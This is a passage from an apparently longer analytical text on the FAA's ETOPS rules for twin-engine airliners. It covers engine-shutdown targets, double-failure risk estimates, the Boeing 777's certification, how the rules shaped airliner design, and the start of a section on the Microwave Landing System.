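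The FAA also commissioned a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1987 the researchers reported that they had found no clear statement of how the FAA assessed the risk. They also noted that the limit assumed still air. At 400 knots, a 120-minute limit allows an aircraft to be 800 nautical miles from an airport. With an 80-knot headwind the diversion would take 150 minutes, but engineers had designed safety equipment such as cargo fire suppression to last little more than 120. The FAA also did not require airlines to practise a diversion on one engine, so a crew's first such diversion might be with passengers on board. The pilots' union asked for the study, but the agency resisted and did not release it until April 1988.

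That December it extended the limit to 180 minutes anyway. This opened routes such as California to Hawaii and gave crews a wider choice of airports in an emergency.

| Year | Longest diversion time, minutes | Where it applied | Target for shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120, or up to 138 in some cases | Approved routes generally | 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 | Approved routes generally | 0.02 |
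| 2000 | 207 | North Pacific, when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route | 0.02 |
| 2007 | 240 or more | Certain remote areas and approved pairs of cities | 0.01 |

### Approval of the aircraft and the airline

The aircraft and the airline need separate ETOPS approvals. The aircraft's approval covers one combination of airframe and engine, so a 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines and a 767 with General Electric engines each need their own.

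Before approving a combination, the FAA checks that the aircraft's systems can support a long diversion, then examines its service record. FAA (2007), the agency's explanation of its later ETOPS rule, says that the combination should normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine hours. At the 180-minute target rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, there would be about five shutdowns in that time. Engineers investigate the cause of each shutdown and list the corrections and maintenance procedures that airlines must follow. FAA's *Appendix K*, which sets out the current design requirements, allows experience with another aircraft to replace some of the hours, but a significant portion must come from the aircraft under review.

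A combination with a rate of 0.05 could qualify for 120 minutes only if the listed corrections could be expected to lower the rate to 0.02. After a year of 120-minute service, it could qualify for 180 minutes.

The airline also advances in stages, normally needing a year's experience with the aircraft before it can use a 120-minute limit and another year at 120 minutes before it can use 180. It must make at least one validation flight. An airline with proven procedures can get accelerated approval in six months, according to Chiles (2007), a guide to the rule for airline operators. Under FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121*, still in force in August 2026, the airline must show that it can achieve and maintain the required engine reliability, and must keep monitoring it after approval.

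### When a fleet exceeds its target

The shutdown rate is a rolling average. Each month, the manufacturer divides the previous 12 months' shutdowns by the engine hours flown in that period. The rate covers every aircraft of that type worldwide, including those that never fly far from an airport.

If the world fleet's rate exceeds its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require corrections or withdraw the ETOPS approval. The FAA can treat a high overall rate as unsafe even if no single cause would be unsafe on its own.

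The engine shutdown rate for a single airline is harder to interpret. In an FAA example, an airline with 100 twins, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. An airline with ten such aircraft accumulates 73,000 hours, so a single shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 and keeps it above 0.01 for a full year. Airlines feared that regulators would revoke their approvals because of bad luck.

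The FAA therefore requires an airline with a high rate to investigate whether there is a common cause or a systemic fault in its procedures, and to report its findings. The threshold is slightly higher than the world-fleet target. The FAA says it will not revoke an approval solely because of a high rate, but if it finds a systemic problem, it can shorten the airline's maximum diversion time or revoke its approval until the airline fixes it.

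### The chance of losing both engines

The shutdown target allows a simple estimate of risk. Suppose a twin-engine aircraft with a 180-minute limit makes an eight-hour flight, and its engines shut down at the target rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 per hour.

- Chance that one engine shuts down during the flight: 2 engines × 8 hours × 0.00002 = 3.2 in 10,000.
- Chance that the other shuts down during a three-hour diversion: 3 hours × 0.00002 = 6 in 100,000.
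- Chance of both: 0.00032 × 0.00006 ≈ 2 in 100 million.

In 2004, airlines worldwide made more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day with twins. If every flight carried this risk, an aircraft would lose both engines in this way about once in 140 years. The fleet had already achieved a shutdown rate of 0.01, which was better than the target. Defense Daily calculated that this rate meant one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights. Halving the shutdown rate divides the risk of a double failure by four, because the calculation multiplies by the rate twice.

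The same calculation can compare the stages, assuming an eight-hour flight for each. The first row uses the 1952 piston-engine failure rate and a 60-minute diversion.

| Diversion time, minutes | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | First shutdown, per 10,000 flights | Second during the diversion, per 100,000 diversions | Both, per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (piston engines) | 0.25 | 40 | 25 | 100 |
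| 120 | 0.05 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 240 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.6 |

Each time the FAA extended the time limit, it also required a lower engine shutdown rate, so the calculated risk fell even though aircraft could fly farther from an airport.

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect. They are calculated as if every shutdown happened at the farthest point from an airport, but most happen closer to one. In roughly the first 13,000 ETOPS flights, from May 1985 to December 1986, airlines reported 25 events involving engines or other major systems. Only six took place more than 60 minutes from an airport.

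The more serious problem is that the calculation multiplies the two chances, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Both engines on a twin have the same design and use fuel from the same aircraft, and the same mechanics may have worked on both. If one shutdown in 17,000 had a cause that also stopped the second engine, the total risk would double. At one in 1,000, the risk would be almost 18 times as high. Testing engines one at a time could not rule out shared causes this rare.

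### Causes that can stop both engines

Maintenance errors were an early concern. In the first months of ETOPS, crews on three flights had to shut down an engine because mechanics' mistakes had left it short of oil. In one case, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox, and the oil leaked out. A mechanic who services both engines may well make the same mistake on each.

The FAA responded by restricting what it calls dual maintenance, in which one technician performs the same task on both engines or on both of any other pair of critical systems. As first published in 2007, the restriction would have forced airlines to schedule a separate maintenance visit for each system, so the agency rewrote it. The version quoted in the FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* lets the same technician do both jobs under the direct supervision of a second qualified person, with a test afterwards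 on the ground and, where necessary, in flight.

Other maintenance rules are meant to catch a fault before it stops an engine. Airlines check the aircraft before each ETOPS departure, track each engine's oil use and look for gradual changes in its performance. By 1992 Pan Am's mechanics had been connecting a laptop to the engines before ocean flights and comparing the readings with earlier ones. After repairing an important system, the airline has to verify that the repair worked.

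Airlines found that these practices saved money. At a 1991 seminar, airline representatives put the average cost of an in-flight shutdown at $850,000, more than a typical aircraft earned in profit in a year. United applied ETOPS maintenance to its four-engine 747s, which did not need it, and had far fewer shutdowns.

Using separate mechanics for each engine cannot prevent a loss of fuel. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 left with only half the fuel it needed because of a mistake in converting units, and both engines stopped. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed at a former air base. In August 2001 another twin lost all its fuel over the Atlantic through a leak its crew did not know about, and they also glided to an airport. The 2007 rule requires a low-fuel warning while there is still enough fuel to divert, but it exempted existing twin-engine types seeking approval for diversions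 of up to 180 minutes.

Ice in the fuel is a third common cause. In January 2008 a British Airways 777 lost thrust from both engines as it approached Heathrow and landed short of the runway. Nobody died. Investigators traced the accident to ice that clogged the heat exchanger in each engine's fuel system. DeSantis does not count this as a failure of ETOPS because the aircraft was about to land. That is a fair description of the rules' record, but the accident still shows that two healthy engines can lose power almost together. An event like this one would also apparently add nothing to the shutdown rate, because the FAA's 2007 definition of an in-flight shutdown leaves out an engine that keeps running but delivers too little thrust.

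Common causes of engine failure weaken the case for twins less than they might seem to, because Taylor's argument applies to them too. Three or four engines would also stop without fuel, and they could all have the same vulnerable part. However, common causes do undermine the claim that a low shutdown rate by itself makes a long diversion safe.

According to DeSantis, no airline had by 2013 lost an aircraft on an ETOPS flight to a danger the rules were meant to prevent. With millions of flights flown, this is good evidence that common-cause failures far from land are very rare, but it cannot confirm a figure as low as 2 in 100 million.

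### Approval of the 777 at entry into service

Under the 1988 rules, a new twin-engine aircraft had to fly shorter routes reliably before it could be approved for longer ones. Boeing's 777 would have needed 250,000 engine hours, and each airline would have waited two years for its 180-minute approval. An airline that bought the aircraft for its range could not have fully used that range during those two years. Boeing therefore asked for a 180-minute approval from the first day of service.

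The FAA was doubtful. Engine makers had made two similar proposals before, and neither engine had met expectations. In 1990 Anthony Broderick, a senior FAA official, said he would not sign an aircraft sales contract that depended on such an approval. But he was willing to consider evidence, and in 1994 the agency adopted special conditions for the 777.

The conditions had five parts:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that a shutdown should not endanger the flight.
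- It had to study what had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft and design the 777 to avoid those problems.
- It had to test the solutions. This included running an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and an aircraft through 1,000.
- Failure rates during these tests had to match those of twins that already had 180-minute approval.
- Boeing had to record every relevant problem and incorporate a proven remedy before approval, and to keep reporting problems promptly afterwards.

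Boeing gave each component a share of the permitted shutdown rate. It built a $370 million laboratory to test the 777's systems together. The aircraft also made eight 180-minute diversions on one engine. These totaled 24 hours, as long as all the diversions 767s had made in their first five years of ETOPS flights combined. FAA staff spent about 120,000 hours on the certification, roughly three times as many as on any previous aircraft.

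Many pilots and passenger advocates thought tests could not replace experience. Robert Reich, a United first officer who followed the project for the pilots' union, called the plan "a pure marketing ploy", though he later wrote that it would make the certification more thorough. A former FAA official who led an airline passengers' association said no amount of testing could replace daily use. Airbus also opposed the plan, but it was selling the four-engine A340 for the same routes.

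The Airbus A320, a twin that had recently entered service, was a weaker example for the critics than it first appeared. After four months its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14, seven times the limit for 180 minutes, and the rate took sixteen months to become acceptable. But the FAA found only two shutdowns in the first two years. The early rate was high because so few aircraft were flying, and the agency concluded that the engines had been reliable from the start. However, two shutdowns are also too few to prove that an engine meets the target.

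The 777's flight tests had the same limitation. By 1995 the aircraft had flown a little over 3,000 hours, or about 6,000 engine hours, while the target was one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Even if the engines had shut down ten times as often as the target allowed, there would have been about a 30 percent chance of seeing no shutdowns during the flight tests. Boeing pointed out that 97 percent of engine problems appear within the first 3,000 flights, so repeated ground tests could uncover most design faults. But the ground tests could not measure the shutdown rate or show how well an airline's own mechanics would maintain the aircraft. The FAA based its approval on Boeing's method of finding and correcting problems, and on some evidence that the method had worked.

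European regulators accepted part of this argument. They gave the 777 a 120-minute limit when it entered service, to be raised to 180 minutes after 20,000 hours for the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines. The General Electric engine needed 50,000 hours because it did not derive from an earlier model. These periods were still too short to measure the rate precisely, but they would have revealed an engine much less reliable than promised while the aircraft was still limited to routes closer to land.

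In May 1995, the FAA approved the 777 for routes that stayed within 180 minutes of an airport when flying on one engine, and United began flying it the next month. To reassure its pilots, the airline kept to 120 minutes for the first few months. In March 2003, the crew of a United 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles had to shut down an engine over the Pacific because a bearing had failed. The plane flew for 177 minutes on the other engine, against headwinds, and landed safely in Hawaii.

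### The 2007 rule and longer diversions

Until 2007, most ETOPS requirements existed only in advisory circulars, policy letters and special conditions. An FAA committee spent two years turning them into a proposed regulation. Its more than 50 members represented airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, foreign regulators and others. The final rule made the 777's approval method available to any manufacturer and allowed twins to fly routes more than 180 minutes from an alternate airport.

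For these longer flights, the FAA required a shutdown rate of 0.01, which engines had already achieved. Before 1985, it had considered 0.02 the best the industry could do. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The FAA wanted a single rate low enough that engines would no longer limit how far a twin could go. The limit would then come from whichever other system had the shortest endurance, such as cargo fire suppression, which must last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

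The FAA's figures support this change of emphasis. A cargo or baggage fire occurs about once in 10 million flight hours, or 80 times in 100 million eight-hour flights. That is about 40 times the calculated chance of losing both engines at the 180-minute target. Most of these fires need not destroy the aircraft, but the crew must reach an airport before the fire suppressant runs out.

Aircraft with more engines face the same danger. They can also lose cabin pressure, which forces them down to about 10,000 feet, where they burn more fuel. Boeing found that a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight with normal fuel reserves could not reach its destination or return to its departure airport if it lost pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours after take-off. The FAA therefore extended many of the ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes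 from an airport. Operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA exempted these aircraft from the ETOPS maintenance requirements, and it left out cargo aircraft with more than two engines because it could not justify the cost.

Under the new rule, most approvals for twins to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport apply only to a particular region, because the FAA accepts that a longer diversion may increase the risk and does not want airlines to use more time than a route requires. A flight from Los Angeles to Tahiti, for instance, can stay within 180 minutes of an airport by flying 240 nautical miles farther than the direct route. Limits over 180 minutes must also account for forecast winds and temperatures, which addresses part of the criticism made in 1987.

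In December 2011 Boeing announced a diversion limit of up to 330 minutes for the 777, and in 2014 European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370. At a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, the calculated chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight with a 370-minute diversion is about 1 in 100 million. That is half the chance calculated for a 180-minute diversion at the 1988 target rate. An aircraft approved for 370 minutes can be more than six hours from the nearest airport, but American airlines must still plan routes that stay within 180 minutes where they can.

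## How the twin-engine rules changed airliner design

The 60-minute rule limited where airlines could fly twin-engine aircraft, but it did not stop manufacturers from building them for long routes. Before 1985, however, American airlines had little reason to buy such an aircraft because they could not fly it directly across the Atlantic. They used aircraft with three or four engines for ocean routes. Twins have since largely replaced those aircraft, and the relaxed rules are one of several reasons.

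### Three engines on the Boeing 727

The 727 entered service in 1964, the year the FAA exempted three-engine aircraft from the 60-minute rule, but Boeing had chosen three engines for other reasons. It was planning a jet for short and medium routes, where distance from an airport seldom mattered. According to DeSantis, half the market wanted two engines, which would cost less to run, and half wanted four, which would perform better.

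One of two other regulations that counted against twins required them to be able to climb after losing an engine. A twin then has half its thrust left, while a four-engine aircraft has three-quarters. To have the same thrust left after a failure, the twin must start with 50 percent more total thrust than the four-engine aircraft, and each of its engines must be three times as powerful. The requirement was especially difficult to meet at high airports such as Denver.

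The other regulation barred a twin from taking off if the clouds were below 300 feet or the visibility was under a mile, while a four-engine aircraft needed only 100 feet and half a mile. Boeing compared a year of New York weather with one airline's 11,041 scheduled departures to find out how much less punctual a twin would be. It concluded that regulators would treat three engines no worse than four, and an FAA official confirmed this in a 1960 letter.

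Boeing put the chance of an engine shutdown on the 727 at 1 in 1,600, and the chance of two unrelated shutdowns at 1 in 7.7 million. The second figure follows if the first covers all three engines together. Each engine then has a chance of 1 in 4,800, and there are three possible pairs:

3 × (1/4,800)² ≈ 1 in 7.7 million.

A twin with the 727's engines would have only one pair that could fail, instead of three, so a double shutdown would be rarer, at 1 in 23 million. But the 727 could still fly on its third engine, while the twin would have to glide.

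When the FAA proposed the exemption in 1963, it suggested that the new jets might deserve the same treatment as four-engine aircraft. In this case, the FAA changed the rule to suit the new jets.

### Wide-body aircraft and the A300

The exemption had a clearer effect on the next generation of airliners. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 entered service in 1971 and the Lockheed L-1011 in 1972. Both had three engines and carried fewer passengers than the four-engine Boeing 747, so airlines could fly them profitably on routes that would not fill a 747. An American airline that wanted a smaller wide-body aircraft for ocean routes needed one with at least three engines.

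The Airbus A300, which Air France received in 1974, had about as many seats as a DC-10 but only two engines, and it cost less to run. ICAO's more lenient guidance let some foreign airlines fly it across the North Atlantic, while Eastern Air Lines needed an exception even for the Caribbean. It was therefore less useful to an American airline. But the A300 sold poorly at first, so lenient rules alone did not create a large market for long-range twins.

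Airbus then began work on the longer-range A310, and Boeing responded with two twins, the 757 and the 767. Boeing launched both in 1978, seven years before the first ETOPS flight. It chose two engines for the 767 to save fuel, and expected some airlines to fly the plane across the Atlantic under the ICAO guidance. The 60-minute rule kept American airlines from using the 767's full range, but it did not prevent the design.

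### Equipment for a long diversion

When the FAA relaxed the rule, it asked for equipment that an ordinary twin did not need. Most of it deals with what happens after an engine stops. The FAA lists these requirements among others:

- The aircraft needs at least three independent electrical generators. Each engine drives one, so an engine failure also removes a source of electricity.
- If the aircraft relies on its auxiliary power unit, a small turbine usually in the tail, the crew must be able to start it in flight after several hours in the cold at high altitude. It must then run reliably until landing.
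- The cargo fire suppression system must outlast the diversion, with a margin in case the aircraft has to wait or make a second approach.
- The aircraft must be able to complete a diversion with ice on its wings and other surfaces.

The 767 already had a generator on each engine and a third on its auxiliary power unit. By mid-1984 Boeing was flight-testing a version with a fourth, driven by a hydraulic motor, which gave the aircraft as much electrical redundancy as the three-engine types on the same routes. The 767 that TWA flew from Boston to Paris in 1985 was an existing model with modifications of this kind. Some of the changes were cheap, such as extending a 767's fire suppression to three hours for the 180-minute limit, which cost about $20,000 per aircraft.

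As the FAA allowed twins longer diversions, it added more requirements. In 2000 it allowed 207-minute diversions in the North Pacific only for aircraft whose electrical system could power at least one fuel pump in each main tank, which effectively excluded the 767. The 2007 rule was stricter for approvals beyond 180 minutes. If a twin uses electric fuel pumps, one in each main tank must be able to run on a power source other than the three required generators.

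The requirement for proven reliability also affected which engines airlines bought. The FAA normally expected 250,000 hours of service. By mid-1984 the 767 with Pratt & Whitney engines had passed that with 276,920 hours, while the 767 with General Electric engines had 191,400. Pratt & Whitney's new PW4000 later lost a Qantas order to an established General Electric engine because it would have needed another year to qualify. The FAA removed much of this disadvantage for new engines when it let Boeing prove the 777's reliability by testing, as described in the previous section.

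### Twins on the North Atlantic

By the winter of 1986, five airlines were flying 49 ETOPS-approved 767s across the North Atlantic. Within six years, twin-engine jets had become the usual aircraft for U.S. airlines on the route.

| Date | Traffic counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1991 | Atlantic crossings by American airlines | Twins on ETOPS flights: more than half |
| April 1992 | North Atlantic crossings by all airlines | Twins on ETOPS flights: one-third |
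| 2005 | Seats between Europe and North America | Boeing 747: 24% |
| 2014 | Transatlantic flights | Boeing 747: 12% |

The 1991 and 1992 figures come from DeSantis, the 2005 figure from Visual Approach's *Transatlantic flying still a widebody business*, and the 2014 figure from the travel website Blue Marine Travel.

One of the two figures for the 747 is a share of seats and the other is a share of flights. A 747 has more seats than most aircraft, so the difference between the figures does not mean that its share halved. Subtracting either figure from the total does not give the share of twins, because the remaining traffic included other aircraft with three or four engines. However, Visual Approach also reports a drastic decrease in very large aircraft over the Atlantic since 2005. The Airbus A380, a four-engine aircraft even larger than the 747, never made up more than 3 percent of transatlantic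 flights. Manufacturers no longer make either aircraft.

Airlines worldwide made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month with twin-engine aircraft in 1985 and about 1,750 a day by 2007, according to *The New FAA ETOPS Rule*, an article by three Boeing employees (Ekstrand, Pandey and Spenser, 2007).

### The 777 against the A340

In the late 1980s, airlines wanted to replace their older long-range aircraft, and three manufacturers offered aircraft with roughly 300 seats but different numbers of engines. McDonnell Douglas offered the three-engine MD-11. Airbus offered essentially the same aircraft in two versions, the twin-engine A330 for medium distances and the four-engine A340 for long ones. Boeing offered the twin-engine 777.

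| Aircraft | Engines | Launched | Sold by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11 | 3 | 1986 | 200 |
| A340 | 4 | 1987 | 377 |
| A330 | 2 | 1987 | more than 1,000 |
| 777 | 2 | 1990 | more than 1,300 |

At first, the rules favoured aircraft with more than two engines. Airlines could fly an MD-11 or A340 across the Pacific on delivery, but could do the same with a 777 only under the FAA's special conditions. The A340 outsold the MD-11, which failed to meet its promised weight, range and fuel consumption.

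Airbus made the number of engines a selling point. In 1999 it ran a campaign that stressed the A340's safety on Pacific routes compared with the 777. According to FlightGlobal, it later revived the idea at the Farnborough air show with the slogan "4 engines 4 long haul", which Boeing ridiculed. Richard Branson, whose airline Virgin Atlantic bought the A340-600, gave other reasons for choosing it. The journalist Mark Pilling quotes him as saying that the engines were British and that only a big aircraft could lower the cost of economy travel.

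The 777's approval for 180-minute diversions on entry into service in 1995 was probably much more important in the A340's failure than the 330-minute limit that followed. Boeing announced the later limit in 2011, a month after Airbus stopped making the A340, so it cannot have caused the failure. The 1995 approval opened nearly every route in the world to the 777. According to the FAA, the main exceptions were the South Polar region, a small part of the South Pacific, and the North Polar region in some winter weather. Those areas had too little traffic to support a separate type of aircraft.

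The effect of the rules is easier to isolate on one of the remaining routes, because the airline already owned both types of aircraft. The Chilean airline LAN flew A340s from Santiago to Sydney and Auckland. It could not use the Boeing 787, a newer twin, on these flights until the 787 received approval for 330 minutes in 2014, according to the magazine Airways.

Comparing the A330 and A340 is also useful because they shared a manufacturer and much of their design. The comparison is imperfect, since the A330 served a larger market of shorter routes. Much of DeSantis's account of the 777 comes from a book by Mohan Pandey, a Boeing insider who wrote the 2007 article with two others. His view of events does not affect the sales figures, but it may affect how much importance he gives to ETOPS.

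### Other explanations for the success of twins

More powerful engines made large twins possible. The first engines for the 777 each produced about 80,000 pounds of thrust. Without that much power, a 300-seat twin could not have climbed on one engine, whatever the rules allowed. Reliable engines were equally necessary, and the rules helped bring them about. The FAA credits ETOPS design and maintenance requirements with much of the improvement in engine shutdown rates after 1985. Regulators relaxed the rule because engines had improved, and the conditions they set gave manufacturers a reason to keep improving them.

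Other countries' experience helps separate the two causes. Thirteen countries allowed some form of extended flight by twins between 1980 and 1985, which suggests that engines were reliable enough for such flights before the FAA permitted them. But the early A300 had found few buyers, and traffic increased greatly only after 1985, when airlines had both a suitable aircraft and a rule that covered American operators.

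Fuel cost also favoured twins. On the six-and-a-half-hour flight from Boston to Paris, the 767 used about 45,000 pounds (6,800 gallons) less fuel than the three-engine L-1011. Each extra dollar per gallon would add $6,800 per flight to the twin's advantage, although the L-1011 could carry more passengers. Higher fuel prices could therefore hasten the switch to twins, but they could not make the flights legal. The 767 already had its fuel advantage while American airlines were waiting for permission to fly it on these routes.

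The demand for smaller aircraft on direct routes is probably the best alternative explanation for the decline of the 747 and A380. DeSantis cites costs for a flight from St. Louis to Paris:

- A 747 with 370 passengers cost $56,000, or $151 each.
- A 767 with 190 passengers cost $30,000, or $158 each.

The twin-engine 767 cost slightly more per passenger than the 747 when both were full, but an airline needed only 190 passengers to fill it. A 747 that was 70 percent full still used about 95 percent of its normal fuel, so its cost per passenger would have risen above $200. Many airlines had bought the 747 for its range and had more seats than they could fill. The 767 could fly almost as far with half the payload, which made direct flights between smaller cities profitable.

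This explanation depends partly on the rules, because an airline could not use a smaller twin on such a route until its regulator allowed it. Single-aisle aircraft now fly some thin routes, such as Hartford to Dublin, but Visual Approach found that the much-discussed move to small aircraft had not happened and that wide-body aircraft still dominated the Atlantic. Demand for smaller aircraft also cannot explain why the 777 outsold the A340, since the 777 was not the smaller of the two.

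The rules seem to have mainly affected when American airlines could use twin-engine aircraft, and whether a large twin such as the 777 could compete from its first day in service. Fuel and maintenance costs would have favoured two engines under any rule that allowed them. Once regulators allowed twins, the size of the market on each route influenced how large the aircraft should be more than the rules did.

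### Demands for more engines or equal rules

Manufacturers' views on safety tended to match the aircraft they were selling. In 1984 McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin, called extended operations a "totally new risk" that no economic gain could justify. Airbus had defended twins at ICAO in 1983, when it was selling the A300, and opposed cutting their limit to 60 minutes. By 1988 it was preparing the four-engine A340 and reportedly feared that 180-minute diversions would produce one or two dramatic incidents and turn the public against twins.

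The pilots' unions were more consistent. In 1983 their international federation adopted a policy much like Boeing's proposal, with requirements for reliable engines and systems, communications and rescue services. The federation wanted the policy to cover aircraft with three and four engines too, and treated the existing safety of those aircraft as the minimum for any long flight. The FAA partly adopted such equal rules more than twenty years later.

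Boeing later made the same argument. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that twins on ETOPS flights had carried enough fire suppressant for a full diversion since 1985, while aircraft with more engines were not required to. In 2003 many 747s carried enough for only 90 minutes. Boeing had a commercial interest in removing an exemption that helped the A340, but a cargo fire far from an airport was a real danger. One experienced ETOPS pilot said he would rather be far from land in a 777 on one engine than in one of the four-engine DC-8s that once flew to Hawaii, with a cargo fire and no extinguishers.

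The main objections to the 2007 rule came from companies that made or operated aircraft with three or four engines. Airbus argued that the new icing requirements made no sense for these aircraft, because they could lose an engine and stay above the altitudes where ice forms, and they almost never lost cabin pressure while cruising. The FAA accepted the first point. On the second, it answered that any aircraft that loses pressure has to descend, however many engines it has. Boeing had counted 73 losses of pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines. Extra engines therefore did not prevent the problem, but without the number of flights by each kind of aircraft, the figures are not enough to compare the risk.

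The resulting rule was a compromise that covered passenger aircraft with three or four engines only when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport. These aircraft had until 2013 to meet the fire suppression requirement, and the FAA exempted them from the maintenance programme because they had more engines and those engines were already reliable. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost their operators and American manufacturers $7.7 million over 16 years. Aircraft with more than two engines still face lighter rules, but airlines must now plan for fires and loss of pressure when flying them on the most remote routes.

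The FAA had proposed requiring twins to have three generators only for approvals beyond 180 minutes, which was weaker than its existing guidance. The Air Line Pilots Association objected, and the FAA responded by requiring three generators on every ETOPS aircraft in the final rule.

### What manufacturers can still choose

Some companies thought the FAA was dictating how they designed their aircraft. Dassault, the French manufacturer, argued that requiring separate power for fuel pumps and valves would "impose a system architecture", and that a rule should set only a safety objective. New World Jet similarly argued that whether an aircraft could fly a route should depend on the probability of failure, not the number of generators.

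The FAA agreed with the principle but still required at least three generators, because it judged that generators were not yet reliable enough for a system with fewer to be safe on a long diversion. Even if generators improve, the requirement will remain until the FAA changes the rule or accepts an equivalent. The manufacturer may choose what drives the generators. The FAA has accepted generators on the auxiliary power unit, back-up generators on the main engines, and ram air turbines, which use the airflow past the aircraft.

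European regulators also considered the American rule too prescriptive. They wanted to put the methods of proving reliability in guidance, so that each manufacturer could agree on its methods with the regulator when applying. The FAA replied that its methods had worked for nearly 20 years and would give new manufacturers a consistent standard. It acknowledged that most of this experience came from the two largest manufacturers. A newcomer may propose another method but has to persuade the FAA to accept it, while Boeing and Airbus already know how to satisfy the existing methods.

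The rules leave manufacturers much freer to choose the number of engines. A manufacturer can build a twin for almost any route if it includes the required equipment and proves the aircraft reliable, or it can add engines and avoid some of the requirements. In 2015 the 747-8, the last version of the 747, became the first four-engine aircraft approved for 330-minute diversions. It could then fly the same remote routes as a 777, but airlines still had to fuel and maintain four engines, and it had far more seats than most routes needed.

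## When certification fixes a design and when it fails

TCAS II and ETOPS both changed airliners across the industry. Seven conditions might explain why, but the two cases share only some of them, so a regulator evidently doesn't need the others.

| Condition | TCAS II | ETOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Operation is unlawful without approval | Yes | Yes, beyond 60 minutes from an airport |
| Makers are few | Yes, except for owners who needed transponders | Yes |
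| The property can be measured | Mainly in simulations | Yes, except for causes that stop both engines |
| A working device exists before the rule | Prototypes on a few aircraft | Yes for the 767, ground and flight tests for the 777 |
| Equipment must interoperate | Yes | No |
| Other countries follow | Yes | Yes, and some had acted earlier |
| An accident supplies political support | Yes | No |

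### Which conditions mattered

Legal requirements had the most effect on what airlines did. Airlines bought almost no collision-avoidance equipment until Congress made it compulsory after the Cerritos collision, and American airlines could not use the 767's full range until the FAA relaxed its 60-minute rule. Europe required existing aircraft to adopt version 7.1 of TCAS II, while the United States still allows older versions of the logic. Airlines can adopt a practice voluntarily when it saves money, as United did when it applied ETOPS maintenance to four-engine aircraft, but most safety equipment only adds to their costs.

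Inspection is easier when there are few companies to inspect. On the 777, the FAA could work closely with Boeing and three engine manufacturers. Having so few is not essential, though, because the FAA could enforce the 1988 transponder rule on thousands of private owners by controlling the airspace they wanted to use.

The regulator also needs something it can measure. For ETOPS, this was the in-flight shutdown rate, and the FAA could set a stricter limit each time it allowed a longer diversion. Midair collisions are too rare to count in this way, so engineers tested TCAS II in simulations. Both methods had important gaps. The shutdown rate is a poor guide to failures that affect both engines, and in the simulations engineers assumed that pilots would respond correctly or not at all.

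The TCAS II deadline was credible because a working device already existed, although Congress acted before airlines had much experience with the device. The FAA took a smaller risk with the 777 because it could withhold approval until Boeing had finished its tests.

Interoperability is not necessary for certification to fix a design, since one airline's engines do not have to communicate with another's. It mainly affects how much detail the regulator has to prescribe. A regulator does not always need an accident either. An accident matters most when a rule imposes a cost the industry does not want to pay. The Cerritos collision helped overcome resistance to a rule that would cost airlines hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas manufacturers and airlines asked for ETOPS because it let them fly profitable routes.

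### The Microwave Landing System

Governments supported the Microwave Landing System (MLS) and agreed to make it the world standard for guiding aircraft to a runway in poor visibility, but it did not replace the instrument landing system (ILS) as intended. The FAA had adopted ILS in 1941, and ICAO followed in 1949. It transmits radio beams that define a single straight path to the runway, usually descending at three degrees.

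ILS has only 40 frequency channels, so airports close together may not have enough of them. FM radio stations can interfere with it, and buildings, aircraft and snow can distort its signal. MLS had a much wider beam, so aircraft could approach from different directions, follow a curved path or descend at up to 15 degrees. In the 1970s ICAO listed 38 requirements for a future landing system. ILS fully met 12 and partly met another 11, while MLS was designed to meet them all, according to the General Accounting Office's *Airspace System* (1992).

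ICAO selected MLS in 1978. Under the agreement, the United States had to install it by 1 January 1998 at every international runway end that had ILS. The FAA planned to buy 1,250 systems for airports across the country, far more than the agreement required.

The agreement required governments to install ground stations, but no operating rule required American airlines to buy receivers. The FAA expected to run the two systems side by side for about 15 years before it could start removing ILS, and airlines could keep using their existing receivers during that time.

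Airlines had good reason to wait, because an MLS receiver was useful only at airports with MLS, and ground stations served only aircraft that carried receivers. TCAS II had avoided this problem by working with transponders that other aircraft already carried. MLS was also expected to cost aircraft owners more than the government. GAO's *Microwave Landing Systems* (1988) reports expected costs of about $1.6 billion for the FAA's ground stations and, for equipping civil aircraft, about $5.1 billion more than staying with ILS.

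The FAA had not shown that the benefits justified this. It had tested the special approaches only away from normal air traffic, and nobody had tested ground units built to the agency's specification. One airline estimated that the equipment for curved approaches would cost $375,000 per aircraft. Airlines doubted that controllers would allow such approaches at many airports, or that their own managers would give up a long straight final approach. Without curved approaches, MLS would do much the same job as ILS.

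The first contract, for 178 systems, fell 27 months behind schedule, mainly because of software problems. Congress refused to pay for more in 1987 and 1988. To choose sites for the first systems, an FAA working group asked airlines whether they would install receivers, and concluded that they would equip 317 aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general then questioned eight of the airlines, which had supposedly promised to equip a total of 263 aircraft, and found that they were willing to equip only 60.

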